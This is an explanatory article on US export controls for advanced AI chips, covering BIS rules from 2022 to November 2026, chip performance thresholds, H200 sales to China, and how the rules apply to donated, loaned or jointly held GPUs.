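# AI chip export controls, donated GPUs and offshore training clusters

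## What do export controls on AI chips restrict?

Export controls on AI chips are government rules about who may obtain the processors that train and run large AI models. The United States has the most far-reaching rules, which are part of its Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The EAR cover trade in goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. China is the main target of the chip rules. BIS (2023) explained these rules by arguing that AI models can improve the design of weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons and surveillance systems, and that China wants such models to overtake the armed forces of the United States and its allies.

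The newest BIS documents use "super intelligence", or SI, where older ones used "artificial intelligence". BIS changed the term after an executive order on the subject, but the chips are the same.

### GPUs, training runs and clusters

A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip that does many calculations in parallel. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images on screens, which requires doing the same arithmetic for many pixels at once. GPUs also suit neural networks, because running a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, and a chip can calculate each cell of the result without waiting for the others. A central processing unit, the general-purpose chip in an ordinary computer, does this work far more slowly.

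An AI model is a long list of numbers, called weights, that turn an input into an output. To train one, developers start with random weights, feed the model examples, measure how far off its predictions are, adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeat. This repetition takes a great deal of computation. A US rule of January 2025, since rescinded, set the threshold for controlled models at 10^26 training operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), according to *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations*, a guide for data-centre operators by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU from 2022, does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second at its peak. At that rate, one H100 would take roughly 1,600 years to do 10^26 operations and 20,000 would take about a month, though in practice they never all run at peak speed.

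Developers spread a training run over a cluster of many AI chips, joined by fast networks so that they can train one model together. Each chip handles a share of the examples or holds a slice of the model. The chips must exchange results at every step before any of them can continue, so slow links leave expensive processors idle. A thousand GPUs scattered across separate offices are therefore not equivalent to a thousand-GPU cluster. The network, power supply and cooling matter nearly as much as the chips.

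AI models also need data and algorithms, but chips are easier to control. Anyone who has data or algorithms can easily copy them and send them abroad in seconds, and much of the useful material is public anyway. A chip is a physical object that a rival has to get from someone, and sellers can count how many they ship. The supply also depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates nearly all of the best ones, and a single Dutch firm, ASML, makes the lithography machines that print their finest features. A government with influence over those companies can influence the whole supply. Chips are still worth smuggling, because they sell for tens of thousands of dollars each and fit in a suitcase, but nobody has found a better point in AI development at which to impose export controls.

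### What counts as an export

The legal definition of "export" covers more than sales abroad. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) includes an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States "in any manner", so a server carried in an employee's luggage counts, as does one sent in a shipping container. If a crate of servers passes through one country on its way to another, the law treats it as an export to the final destination. The definition also includes a "deemed export", in which someone inside the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person. For example, an engineer who shows restricted chip-making know-how to a foreign colleague in California has exported it, even though nothing has left the country.

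The EAR also covers AI chips after they arrive abroad, through rules on reexports and in-country transfers. BIS defines a reexport as the shipment of a controlled item from one foreign country to another. Its *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* (2016) defines an in-country transfer as "a change in end use or end user" within the same foreign country. For example, a company in Singapore may need US permission to sell its GPU servers to another firm in Singapore.

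The hardware therefore stays under American jurisdiction, and the controls apply to it "in perpetuity", according to Greenberg Traurig's lawyers. They warn that a data-centre operator outside the United States breaks the law if it buys GPUs knowing that someone exported them without the required licence. They put the civil penalty at about $370,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For a shipment of GPU servers, twice the value is usually the larger amount.

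When the law requires permission for a transaction, the exporter usually needs a licence, which BIS grants on application for that particular transaction. BIS publishes in advance how it will review applications. Under a presumption of denial it will probably refuse, under a presumption of approval it will probably agree, and under case-by-case review it decides on the facts. A licence exception lets an exporter go ahead without applying if the transaction meets set conditions. In 2023 BIS created an exception called Notified Advanced Computing, which lets exporters of certain less sensitive chips notify BIS beforehand instead of seeking a licence. Many transactions need neither a licence nor an exception, because an item can be subject to the EAR and still not require permission for export to most destinations.

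### Chips made outside the United States

A rule that covered only goods leaving American ports would miss most AI chips. They are made in Taiwan, packaged and assembled into servers elsewhere in Asia, and delivered to buyers without ever entering the United States.

BIS reaches these chips through its foreign direct product rules, which depend on how an item was made. Under BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a foreign-made item falls under the EAR if it is the direct product of specified technology or software, or if it comes from a plant that is itself such a product or has a "major component" that is. A major component is any equipment essential to producing the item, including testing equipment. This test is easy to meet because American firms supply many of the machines that deposit, etch and inspect the layers of a chip.

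An AI chip can come under the EAR even when no American firm is a party to the sale. This could happen if a company outside the United States designs the chip, a Taiwanese factory makes it using American inspection machines, and the buyer is in Thailand. The seller then has to work out separately whether the sale needs a licence, based on the chip, destination, buyer and purpose. The version of the rule for advanced computing chips applies to destinations worldwide. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) calls it "a major development" that BIS kept this worldwide reach in November 2026 while scrapping most of the January 2025 rule that had established it. A factory that used no American tools, software or know-how would still be outside the rule.

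The small number of factories also helps BIS guard against chip designers understating what their chips can do. BIS requires the companies that fabricate and package advanced chips to presume that an advanced logic chip belongs to the most tightly controlled class unless they can show otherwise. They can do this, for instance, with an approved designer's data sheet or, if BIS accepts the place or the company that packaged the chip, with an estimate that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The November 2026 rule removed some of these options for designers in countries that need a licence for AI chips.

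### Which chips the rules cover

Every controlled item has an Export Control Classification Number, a short code that determines which restrictions apply. The two codes that matter most for AI are 3A090, which covers chips, and 4A090, which covers the computers that contain them. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the chip thresholds in terms of total processing performance (TPP), which is the amount of arithmetic a chip can do, and performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic circuits in square millimetres.

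| Entry | What falls under it |
|---|---|
| 3A090.a | Chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, or with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | Chips with a TPP from 2,400 to just under 4,800 and a density from 1.6 to just under 5.92, or with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density from 3.2 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.c | High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside AI processors, that moves more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre |
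| 4A090.a | Computers, circuit assemblies and components containing a chip that meets the 3A090.a limit |

The formula for TPP is short:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, which is the basic step of that grid multiplication. The 2 is there because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. If a chip contains several processing units, the exporter adds up their scores.

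The speed advertised on a chip's data sheet already includes the factor of 2 in the TPP formula, so an exporter only needs to multiply that speed by the bit length of the operations. The H100 is advertised at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. That is more than three times the limit of 4,800, which a chip reaches at 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second.

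Multiplying by bit length keeps the score from depending on which speed the manufacturer quotes. Chips multiply shorter numbers faster, so their operations per second rise as precision falls. At 16 bits, the H100 does about half as many operations per second as at 8 bits, but on numbers twice as long, so the TPP is the same. If the results differ between precisions, the highest one counts. Some chips can also skip multiplications by zero, a technique called sparsity, but BIS's definition counts only the dense figure when a chip handles both. Nvidia's advertised sparse 8-bit speed for the H100 is double the dense one and would give a TPP near 31,700 if it were used.

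Performance density deals with small chips. A designer could stay under 4,800 by making a chip half the size, and a buyer could then simply order twice as many. The density test catches such a chip if it does a lot for its area, though only down to a TPP of 1,600. Below that, neither 3A090.a nor 3A090.b applies. (The H100's die measures about 814 square millimetres, which puts its density above 19, so it fails both tests comfortably.)

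BIS made allowances for gaming chips. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres fall outside 3A090.a and 3A090.b if their TPP is below 4,800, and more powerful ones may qualify for a licence exception. This distinction is slightly awkward because it depends on the manufacturer's intentions, and a gaming GPU multiplies matrices just as well in a data centre.

Entry 4A090 extends the chip controls to computers, because data-centre GPUs are rarely shipped on their own. Buyers order servers, typically containing eight GPUs, so a control on chips alone would have little effect. BIS has also added ".z" paragraphs to several older codes to cover products such as GPU servers with encryption features, which might otherwise be classified as security equipment and exported under the rules for that equipment.

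TPP has become the standard unit of American chip policy. It measures a single chip's peak arithmetic performance but not how fast data reaches the processor, which often determines how fast a model runs. In January 2026, BIS opened case-by-case review for sales to China of some chips with a TPP below 21,000, such as Nvidia's H200, and added a separate ceiling on memory bandwidth, apparently to address this gap (BIS, 2026).

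### Destination, end user and end use

Whether a chip needs a licence depends on the item, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it (BIS 2020), so the chip's code alone is not enough to decide. A government can write a control in three ways, based on the destination, the recipient or the use.

A control by destination is the simplest to follow, because the exporter only has to check the delivery address. China is under such a control because it is in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, and the chip rules treat Macau the same way. Since 19 November 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has also required a licence to send advanced AI chips to Malaysia, unless the chips are for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the exporter files the required reports.

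Some controls apply by end user because addresses are easy to change, so the exporter has to find out who the customer is. The most important of these for AI chips is the headquarters test, which treats a company as Chinese, wherever it operates, if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. In guidance dated May 2026, BIS (2026) confirmed that the licence requirement applies even when the company itself is located elsewhere. Shipping H100s to the Frankfurt office of a Beijing company therefore requires a licence, although shipping them to a German-owned firm in the same city may not.

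An end-use control requires the exporter to know what the buyer will do with the chips, which is the hardest thing to find out. Under the November 2026 rule, an exporter needs a licence for chips bound for a data centre anywhere in the world if it has "knowledge" that the data centre will supply a significant volume of computing power to companies headquartered in China. This applies even if the data centre's owner is Malaysian, Emirati or American. The EAR defines "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability that something will happen, so an exporter cannot protect itself by choosing not to ask.

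The choice among these forms has had consequences. BIS introduced the headquarters test in November 2023 as an end-user control. In January 2025 it moved the part covering the most powerful chips into a new worldwide licence requirement, and four months later it announced that it would not enforce the rule containing that requirement. Morrison Foerster's lawyers say the law was then unclear, and companies could not be sure which of the older restrictions still applied after the rule was abandoned.

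### Hardware and access

Nearly all of these controls apply to physical hardware. Export, reexport and in-country transfer refer to hardware that moves or changes hands, and TPP measures the processing performance of the chips inside it. A developer can train a model without possessing that hardware if it has an account, a network connection and enough time on someone else's cluster. Its engineers can send the training data from another continent, start and monitor the run remotely, and download the finished weights, while every chip stays where the exporter declared it would be.

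Announcing the November 2026 rule, BIS (2026) said that the growth of cloud computing had made this kind of use "increasingly possible", and that the rule would bring protections on remote access closer to the existing ones on physical shipment. Chips were attractive to control because officials can count and locate them, but that is of limited help when a user runs them remotely and receives only the resulting data.

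## Which countries and companies may receive the chips?

BIS has rewritten the rules on physical deliveries of AI chips about once a year since 2022. Its first rule covered shipments to China. By November 2026, a buyer's chances of receiving chips depended on where the chips were going, where the buyer was headquartered and, for some sales to China, how many chips of the same model American customers had already received. BIS made most of the changes to close gaps in its earlier rules. The main exception came in January 2026, when it made some sales to China easier.

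### October 2022: shipments to China

BIS released its first AI chip controls on 7 October 2022. It created new classification entries for advanced chips and the computers that contain them, and required a licence to send either to China. It extended the requirement to Macau a few months later. The October rule also restricted supplies for Chinese supercomputers and for factories making advanced chips, so that Chinese companies could not make the chips they could no longer buy.

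This was an interim final rule, so BIS could put it into effect before considering public comments. One commenter asked for more notice before such rules took effect. BIS replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key chip-making tools and stockpile supercomputer parts. Another commenter said that only a small group of specialists could understand the rule, so smaller firms would either break it unknowingly or turn away legal business to be safe. BIS disagreed, but it simplified the thresholds a year later.

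The 2022 version of those thresholds required a licence only for chips that exceeded a limit on processing power and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia soon designed two chips for China, the A800 and H800, which matched its A100 and H100 in the arithmetic used for AI but had links slow enough to avoid the licence requirement. Slower links handicap a training cluster, but engineers can partly work around them. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s.

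The licence requirement depended mostly on the delivery address, so a Chinese company could often avoid it by ordering chips for a subsidiary in another country.

### October 2023: more countries and the headquarters test

BIS addressed both problems in October 2023 with a rule that took effect on 17 November. The rule dropped link speed as a criterion and based the thresholds on total processing performance (TPP) and performance density, which brought the A800 and H800 under export controls.

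BIS also extended the licence requirement to Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except for countries that also belong to groups A:5 or A:6. The D groups are US lists of countries that raise concerns about national security (D:1) or missile technology (D:4), or that are under arms embargoes (D:5). The A groups consist of allies and other partners. The countries covered by the extension included Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which both wanted to build large data centres.

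BIS promised to review applications for most of these countries under a presumption of approval, but kept the presumption of denial for Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, as it did for China. It would therefore probably approve chips for a data centre in Riyadh, but only after reviewing the application.

The headquarters test covered subsidiaries by requiring exporters to check the buyer's ultimate parent company. If a German firm belongs to a Singaporean holding company that is owned by a company in Shenzhen, the German firm counts as Chinese, and a sale to it needs a licence that BIS will probably refuse.

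But a company's headquarters and its investors can be in different countries. A Singaporean company with Chinese founders and mostly Chinese shareholders meets the test only if it has a parent company headquartered in China. BIS returned to this problem in November 2026 when, as part of its new control on data centres, it told chip exporters, foundries and data centres to check their customers for "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in the arms-embargoed countries or Macau.

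In 2024, BIS extended its Validated End User programme to data centres. This let operators in countries under the licence requirement receive chips through a simpler process after passing a security review.

The 2023 rule still depended heavily on exporters recognising Chinese buyers. A sale to Malaysia or Singapore usually needed no licence unless the buyer had a Chinese headquarters, so if the exporter missed that, BIS had no application to examine. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) cited "credible open-source reporting" that Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in a range of uncontrolled countries.

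### January 2025: a licence for the whole world

Under the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in the last days of the Biden administration, exporters would need a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country.

BIS wanted to use licences to influence where the largest clusters were built, without stopping the trade. It argued that there was some risk of theft or diversion even when the buyer was trustworthy and the country was an ally with good export controls. But it also argued that the world would miss many of the benefits of AI if foreign companies could not get chips in large numbers, and that American developers might need to build big clusters abroad. Officials would consider the sensitivity of the destination, the amount of computing power and the security measures the recipient had agreed to.

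Commentators usually describe the result as three tiers of countries:

- The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Britain and the Netherlands. Buyers there could receive chips with few restrictions.
- The middle tier included most other countries, among them India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland. BIS planned to cap the chips that each of these countries could receive under ordinary licences at a total of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s.
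- The bottom tier consisted of the arms-embargoed countries and Macau, where BIS would still presume denial.

Companies could avoid the middle-tier caps by becoming validated end users. According to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS divided the data-centre programme in two. American companies and those from certain allied and partner countries could apply for "universal" status, which would let them build data centres anywhere except arms-embargoed countries under a single authorisation. Companies from any other country that was not arms-embargoed could apply for "national" status, which covered one country at a time. BIS had previously considered where a company was headquartered mainly to exclude Chinese buyers, but it now also used this to decide which companies qualified for easier treatment.

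Small buyers could also get chips under a licence exception called Low Processing Performance, which allowed each recipient up to 26.9 million TPP of chips per calendar year, in any number of shipments, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking*. That is about 1,700 H100s, which at peak speed would need almost a year to do 10^26 operations, the rule's threshold for a controlled model. But the allowance renewed every January, so a buyer could have owned about 5,100 H100s after three years. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) points out that the recipient was whoever owned the chips. BIS therefore counted chips by owner, which could give a different total from counting them by data centre.

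Another exception, Advanced Compute Manufacturing, covered chips shipped for development, production or storage. Companies could not use it for chips that would train an AI model. BIS also put export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models, under a new entry, 4E091.

The Diffusion Rule would have closed much of the gap left in 2023, because a sale to Malaysia or Singapore would have needed either a licence or an exception with conditions. But BIS would have had to supervise trade with nearly every country, including friendly ones that had done nothing suspicious. Industry and several American partners and allies protested. The Trump administration had abandoned the rule by 15 May 2025, the deadline for exporters to comply.

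### May 2025 to May 2026: a rule nobody enforced

BIS announced in a press release that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, would later publish a regulation formally rescinding it, and would replace it. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) observed in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that more than a year later there was still no replacement. In the meantime, the Diffusion Rule remained in the EAR.

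This left the headquarters test in doubt. The Diffusion Rule had moved the part of the test covering the most powerful chips from § 744.23 of the EAR to § 742.6, as part of the worldwide licence requirement that BIS was no longer enforcing.

Suppose that in late 2025 a seller received an order for H100s from the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company. The seller could have argued that it needed no licence, because the only provision requiring one was part of a rule that BIS had promised not to enforce. A more cautious lawyer would have replied that BIS had never said it was giving up the 2023 test. Although BIS worried most about the more powerful chips, the law was clearer about the weaker ones in 3A090.b, because the test for those had stayed in § 744.23.

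On 12 May 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, decided that the press release was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. Under that decision, the policy of non-enforcement could not formally take effect until BIS submitted it to both houses of Congress and the head of the GAO. Rosenbaum and Levitt thought the practical effect would be small, because the GAO cannot make BIS enforce anything.

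BIS answered the question about subsidiaries on 31 May 2026. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that the headquarters test had stayed in force throughout. BIS reasoned that the test predated the Diffusion Rule, so the promise not to enforce the worldwide requirement had covered only chips for companies without a Chinese headquarters or parent.

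This is a reasonable reading, since non-enforcement was BIS's promise about its own conduct and BIS could say how far that promise went. It would have been more useful a year earlier, before companies had signed contracts and installed servers. BIS made some allowance for this by telling "bona fide" data-centre operators who otherwise complied with the EAR that the guidance did not oblige them to stop using, storing or servicing their chips "until further notice". It did not define a bona fide operator or declare the original sales legal, but referred companies to its procedure for disclosing their own violations.

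### January 2026: H200s for China

BIS loosened its controls on chip exports to China in January 2026. President Trump had said in 2025, after a summit with President Xi Jinping, that he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to approved Chinese customers. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved such sales from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000, its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and it was already on sale in the United States when the rule appeared.

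BIS named two examples, the H200 and AMD's MI325X. The H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory. It has the same TPP, about 15,800, and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second. The MI325X is just under both limits, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000. Nvidia's newer B200 far exceeds both. BIS therefore appears to have chosen the chips first and then set the limits just above them.

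The conditions are demanding, and several of them protect American buyers:

- **Supply:** The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay any orders from American customers for advanced chips, and will not take up factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for them.
- **Volume:** The total TPP of a given chip sent to China and Macau may not exceed half of the total that American customers have received since the chip went on sale. If they have received a million H200s, for example, Chinese customers may receive up to 500,000.
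- **Testing:** An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States must check every shipment there before export. It may test a sample of the chips, and it may not have a financial stake in the buyer or the seller.
- **Users:** The chips may not go to military users or serve military purposes. The buyer must screen its own customers to stop such users from gaining remote access, and the exporter must give BIS a list of remote users from China and seven other countries. A cloud provider that receives the chips may not pass on model weights trained on them to users that BIS does not know about, unless BIS agrees.

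With the last condition, BIS was already regulating remote use through a licence for physical chips, ten months before its general rule on the subject.

BIS limited the new policy to chips exported from the United States and kept the presumption of denial for chips sent to China from anywhere else. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips have to go to the United States for testing before they can be shipped to China. They also incur a 25% US tariff on entry, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne.

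BIS also kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' operations outside China. It would therefore consider a Beijing company's application for H200s on its merits if the chips were for a data centre in Beijing, but would probably deny it if they were for the company's office in Frankfurt.

### What the United States approved and what China received

Export licence applications are normally confidential. On 19 November 2026, Representative Brian Mast, chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his powers under the Export Control Reform Act to release information about Nvidia's and AMD's applications to sell to China (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority*, 2026). According to the committee's figures, the US had approved the sale of almost 900,000 chips within six months (CNA, *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips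 to China*, 2026).

Some of the buyers were on the Pentagon's list of companies it considers linked to the Chinese military. A sale to a listed company does not necessarily breach the ban on military users, because the EAR has its own definition of a military end user, and a company can be on the list without meeting it.

Far fewer chips had reached Chinese data centres. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived in mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

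By then, China also required permission to import H200s. Beijing wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology. The first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August under import licences that China grants case by case, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Each company reportedly had American permission for up to 100,000 chips, but had to keep most of them outside the mainland.

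In early November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland, according to two unnamed people in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), another Reuters report. American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so for BIS these chips had already arrived, though the companies that wanted to train models on the mainland did not yet have them. AsiaOne reported later that month that several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s. That is enough for a large cluster, which could do 10^26 operations in about two months at peak speed, but it is only a tenth of the reported allowance.

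On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, to China and had no current plans to resume. She said it had sold $2.4 billion of them there in the quarter ending on 25 October, but did not explain why it had stopped.

Her sales figure is hard to reconcile with the stockpile. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 H200s, while 600,000 would cost $18 billion. Kessler's evidence in July suggests that few of the chips could have been there before the summer. Nvidia may not have counted chips in storage as sold, or the unnamed sources may have overstated the stockpile. Either way, the nearly 900,000 approvals are a poor measure of how much computing power China gained.

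### November 2026: five more countries and the end of the Diffusion Rule

BIS's rule of 19 November 2026 is best known for its control on data centres that supply computing power to Chinese companies, but it also changed who may receive chips. According to Morrison Foerster's lawyers, it restored the earlier licence requirements for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and extended them to five countries that had not needed licences before the Diffusion Rule: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

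BIS chose these five because it saw a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. The requirement addresses a weakness that had remained since 2023. Previously, an exporter to Malaysia had to apply only if it recognised the buyer as Chinese. It now has to apply for almost any buyer, and officials can examine the buyer themselves.

BIS excluded companies with American headquarters from this requirement, so an American cloud company can still receive chips at its data centre in Malaysia without a licence, as long as the exporter reports the transaction to BIS. A Japanese or Malaysian company needs a licence to receive the same chips there. BIS presumably considers American companies easier to supervise, and they have much to lose if they break American law. But the exclusion also gives them a commercial advantage over local competitors, as universal validated status would have done under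 the Diffusion Rule.

The table below gives the licence requirements for the most powerful chips after the November changes. It leaves out licence exceptions and the separate control on data centres. A buyer counts as headquartered in a country if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there.

| Where the chips are going | Buyer with headquarters in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country | Buyer with US headquarters | Other buyers |
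|---|---|---|---|
| China, Macau and other arms-embargoed countries | Licence | Licence | Licence |
| Other countries under the restored requirement, such as Saudi Arabia | Licence | Licence | Licence |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Licence | No licence, if the exporter reports | Licence |
| Most other countries, such as Germany and Japan | Licence | No licence | No licence |

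The remaining gap is in the bottom row. Outside the listed countries, exporters still have to identify Chinese buyers without help from a licensing officer, and smugglers can move their business there. BIS seems to expect this. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS also warned that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips or a lower standing in the American export control system. Unlike the Diffusion Rule, which made nearly every country subject to licensing from the start, the new system begins with a short list and relies on BIS to notice when more countries should be added.

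BIS formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule in the same document, eighteen months after announcing that it would. It removed the worldwide licence requirement, several licence exceptions and the controls on model weights. It kept the manufacturing exception, the worldwide reach of its rule on foreign-made chips, and the headquarters test.

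## Does giving chips away count as exporting them?

Yes, the same licence rules apply to AI chips whether the recipient pays the full price, a token amount or nothing. BIS warns in its basic guidance that anything subject to the EAR may need a licence before shipment, "including items sent as gifts or donations". An American charity needs a licence to give H100s to a laboratory in Riyadh, just as Nvidia would to sell them there.

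Export controls apply to donated chips as well as sold ones, because the legal definitions of an export and an in-country transfer do not mention a price or even a change of ownership. A donor has to ask the same four questions as a seller, about the item, the destination, the recipient and the use.

Ignoring payment makes sense because an H100 trains a model equally well whoever paid for it, and because an exemption for gifts would be easy to abuse. Officials would have to prove that money paid for something else was really for the chips. The drawback is that donors are often charities or universities, which are less likely than chip sellers to employ export lawyers. A university that wants to send its old cluster to a partner abroad may not realise that it would count as an exporter.

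Payment does matter for some licence exceptions in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 740*, but a low price rarely helps the exporter. For example, the exception for low-value shipments uses the selling price or the American market price, whichever is higher, so an exporter cannot qualify an expensive item by charging less for it.

### The exception for gifts and donations

Part 740 includes an exception, called GFT, for gift parcels from individuals and humanitarian donations from charities, with different conditions for each.

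An individual may send a gift parcel to another individual, or to a religious, charitable or educational organisation. The recipient must get it free, apart from import duties and handling fees, and may not resell it. The parcel can contain food, medicines, clothing, seeds, fishing equipment, soap-making equipment and most other things "of a type normally sent as gifts between individuals". The quantity must also be normal for a gift. For example, BIS says that one watch qualifies but several do not. The contents can't be worth more than $800 at American retail prices, and a donor may generally send the same recipient only one parcel a month.

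An H100 costs tens of thousands of dollars, so its value alone disqualifies it from the gift exception. A gaming card is a more plausible gift, but many gaming cards are outside the chip controls and don't need an exception.

Charities can send more, since there is no $800 limit on humanitarian donations. The donor must be an American charity with an established record of such work, and the goods must be free to the beneficiaries and meet "basic human needs", which BIS defines as health, food, clothing, shelter and education. The charity must also be able to verify that the goods reach the right people. It can do this by keeping permanent staff in the country, sending its own staff to make spot checks, or working with another charity that has a monitoring system.

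A charity that gave GPUs to a university would have a weak case for using the exception on the grounds that they were for education. The exception covers only goods on a separate list of eligible items, and it excludes "large-scale projects" of the kind that drive general economic growth, such as dams and hydroelectric plants. A training cluster with its own power supply and cooling is more like one of these projects than like school supplies.

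Both parts of the exception exclude goods that BIS controls for certain reasons, including national security, but these exclusions may not cover chips. BIS defends the chip rules on national security grounds, but it put its worldwide chip control in a different legal category, "regional stability", which neither part excludes. Some GPU servers may be excluded anyway. For instance, gift parcels cannot contain goods that BIS controls as encryption items, and some servers have encryption features.

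For an ordinary AI chip, the main barriers are value, quantity and purpose. The $800 limit will exclude fewer chips as today's models lose value, but building a cluster from one parcel a month would take a very long time.

### Which exceptions remain for advanced chips

The details of the gift exception do not matter for advanced AI chips going to the countries that most concern the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), because exporters cannot use it there. Section 740.2(a)(9) lists the only exceptions available for these chips when they go to the country groups covered by the October 2023 rule, or to companies anywhere that meet the headquarters test, and the gift exception is not on the list. When BIS confirmed in May 2026 that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries needed licences, it referred exporters to this section for any exceptions.

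As the text stood in December 2025, three of the remaining exceptions might have interested a donor.

The first is Notified Advanced Computing. Its companion, Advanced Computing Authorized, applies to exports that do not involve China or other arms-embargoed countries. Neither covers data-centre chips that meet the 3A090.a limit, such as the H100. Both cover some powerful gaming GPUs, but the exporter must first obtain a written purchase order unless the GPUs are commercial samples. A donor would not normally have a purchase order, so selling such a GPU can be easier than donating it.

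Another exception lets US government agencies send goods abroad without a licence for a programme with a foreign government or an international organisation, if the programme is authorised by law and under presidential control. The government could in principle donate AI chips to a foreign ministry this way. A private foundation could not use the exception by asking an embassy to forward its gift, because BIS excludes cases in which an agency merely passes on goods for someone else. BIS also specifies that the American Red Cross does not count as a government agency.

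The exception for repairs and replacements comes closest to allowing a private company to send a free chip. A supplier may replace a defective unit that it exported lawfully, and for many destinations the Bureau of Industry and Security requires the replacement to be free of charge, apart from transport and labour. But the old unit must be destroyed or returned, and the new one must not perform better. The supplier also cannot send extra units as spares, so the recipient ends up with no more computing power than it originally had.

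In December 2025, Malaysia was not in the country groups this restriction covered. BIS amended Part 740 in November 2026, in the same rule that introduced the licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries. Even if the restriction still does not cover Malaysia, the gift exception's own conditions would exclude a shipment of H100s.

An exception may also leave other licence requirements in place. Part 740 deals mainly with requirements based on the item and its destination. It refers exporters to Part 744 of the EAR for requirements based on the end user or end use, which include the November 2026 control on data centres serving Chinese companies. Even if a donor qualified for the gift exception, they would still have to comply with that control.

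### Loans and joint ventures

A loan is also an export, even if the lender keeps legal ownership and expects the chips back. The exception for temporary exports (TMP) may not cover a loan, because BIS designed most of it for exporters who use their own equipment abroad.

An engineer from California could take a GPU workstation to a client in Germany as a "tool of trade", as long as she or her employer kept it under their "effective control". A manufacturer could demonstrate a server at a trade fair, but for no more than 120 days at one site, and it could use the server only as much as the demonstration required. In both cases the equipment has to come back within a year, unless BIS extends the limit to as much as four years. An exporter may not use the exception if it knows the equipment will stay abroad longer than allowed, or if it plans to lease or rent it out there.

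A foundation that lends servers to a foreign university for a research project does not meet these conditions, because the university would control the servers and use them for its own work. For the restricted countries and companies, Section 740.2(a)(9) further limits the exception to temporary exports for inspection, testing, calibration and repair, so even the engineer would need a licence to take her workstation to Saudi Arabia.

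Lending hardware is different from lending time on hardware that the owner keeps. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The November 2026 rule narrowed that position.

Joint ventures are harder to classify because the chips may not move. Suppose an American cloud company has 100 GPU servers in Malaysia, which it received without a licence because it is headquartered in the US. It contributes them to a joint venture with a local telecoms firm in exchange for shares. The servers stay in the same racks and no money changes hands, but the contribution is an in-country transfer because the joint venture is now the end user.

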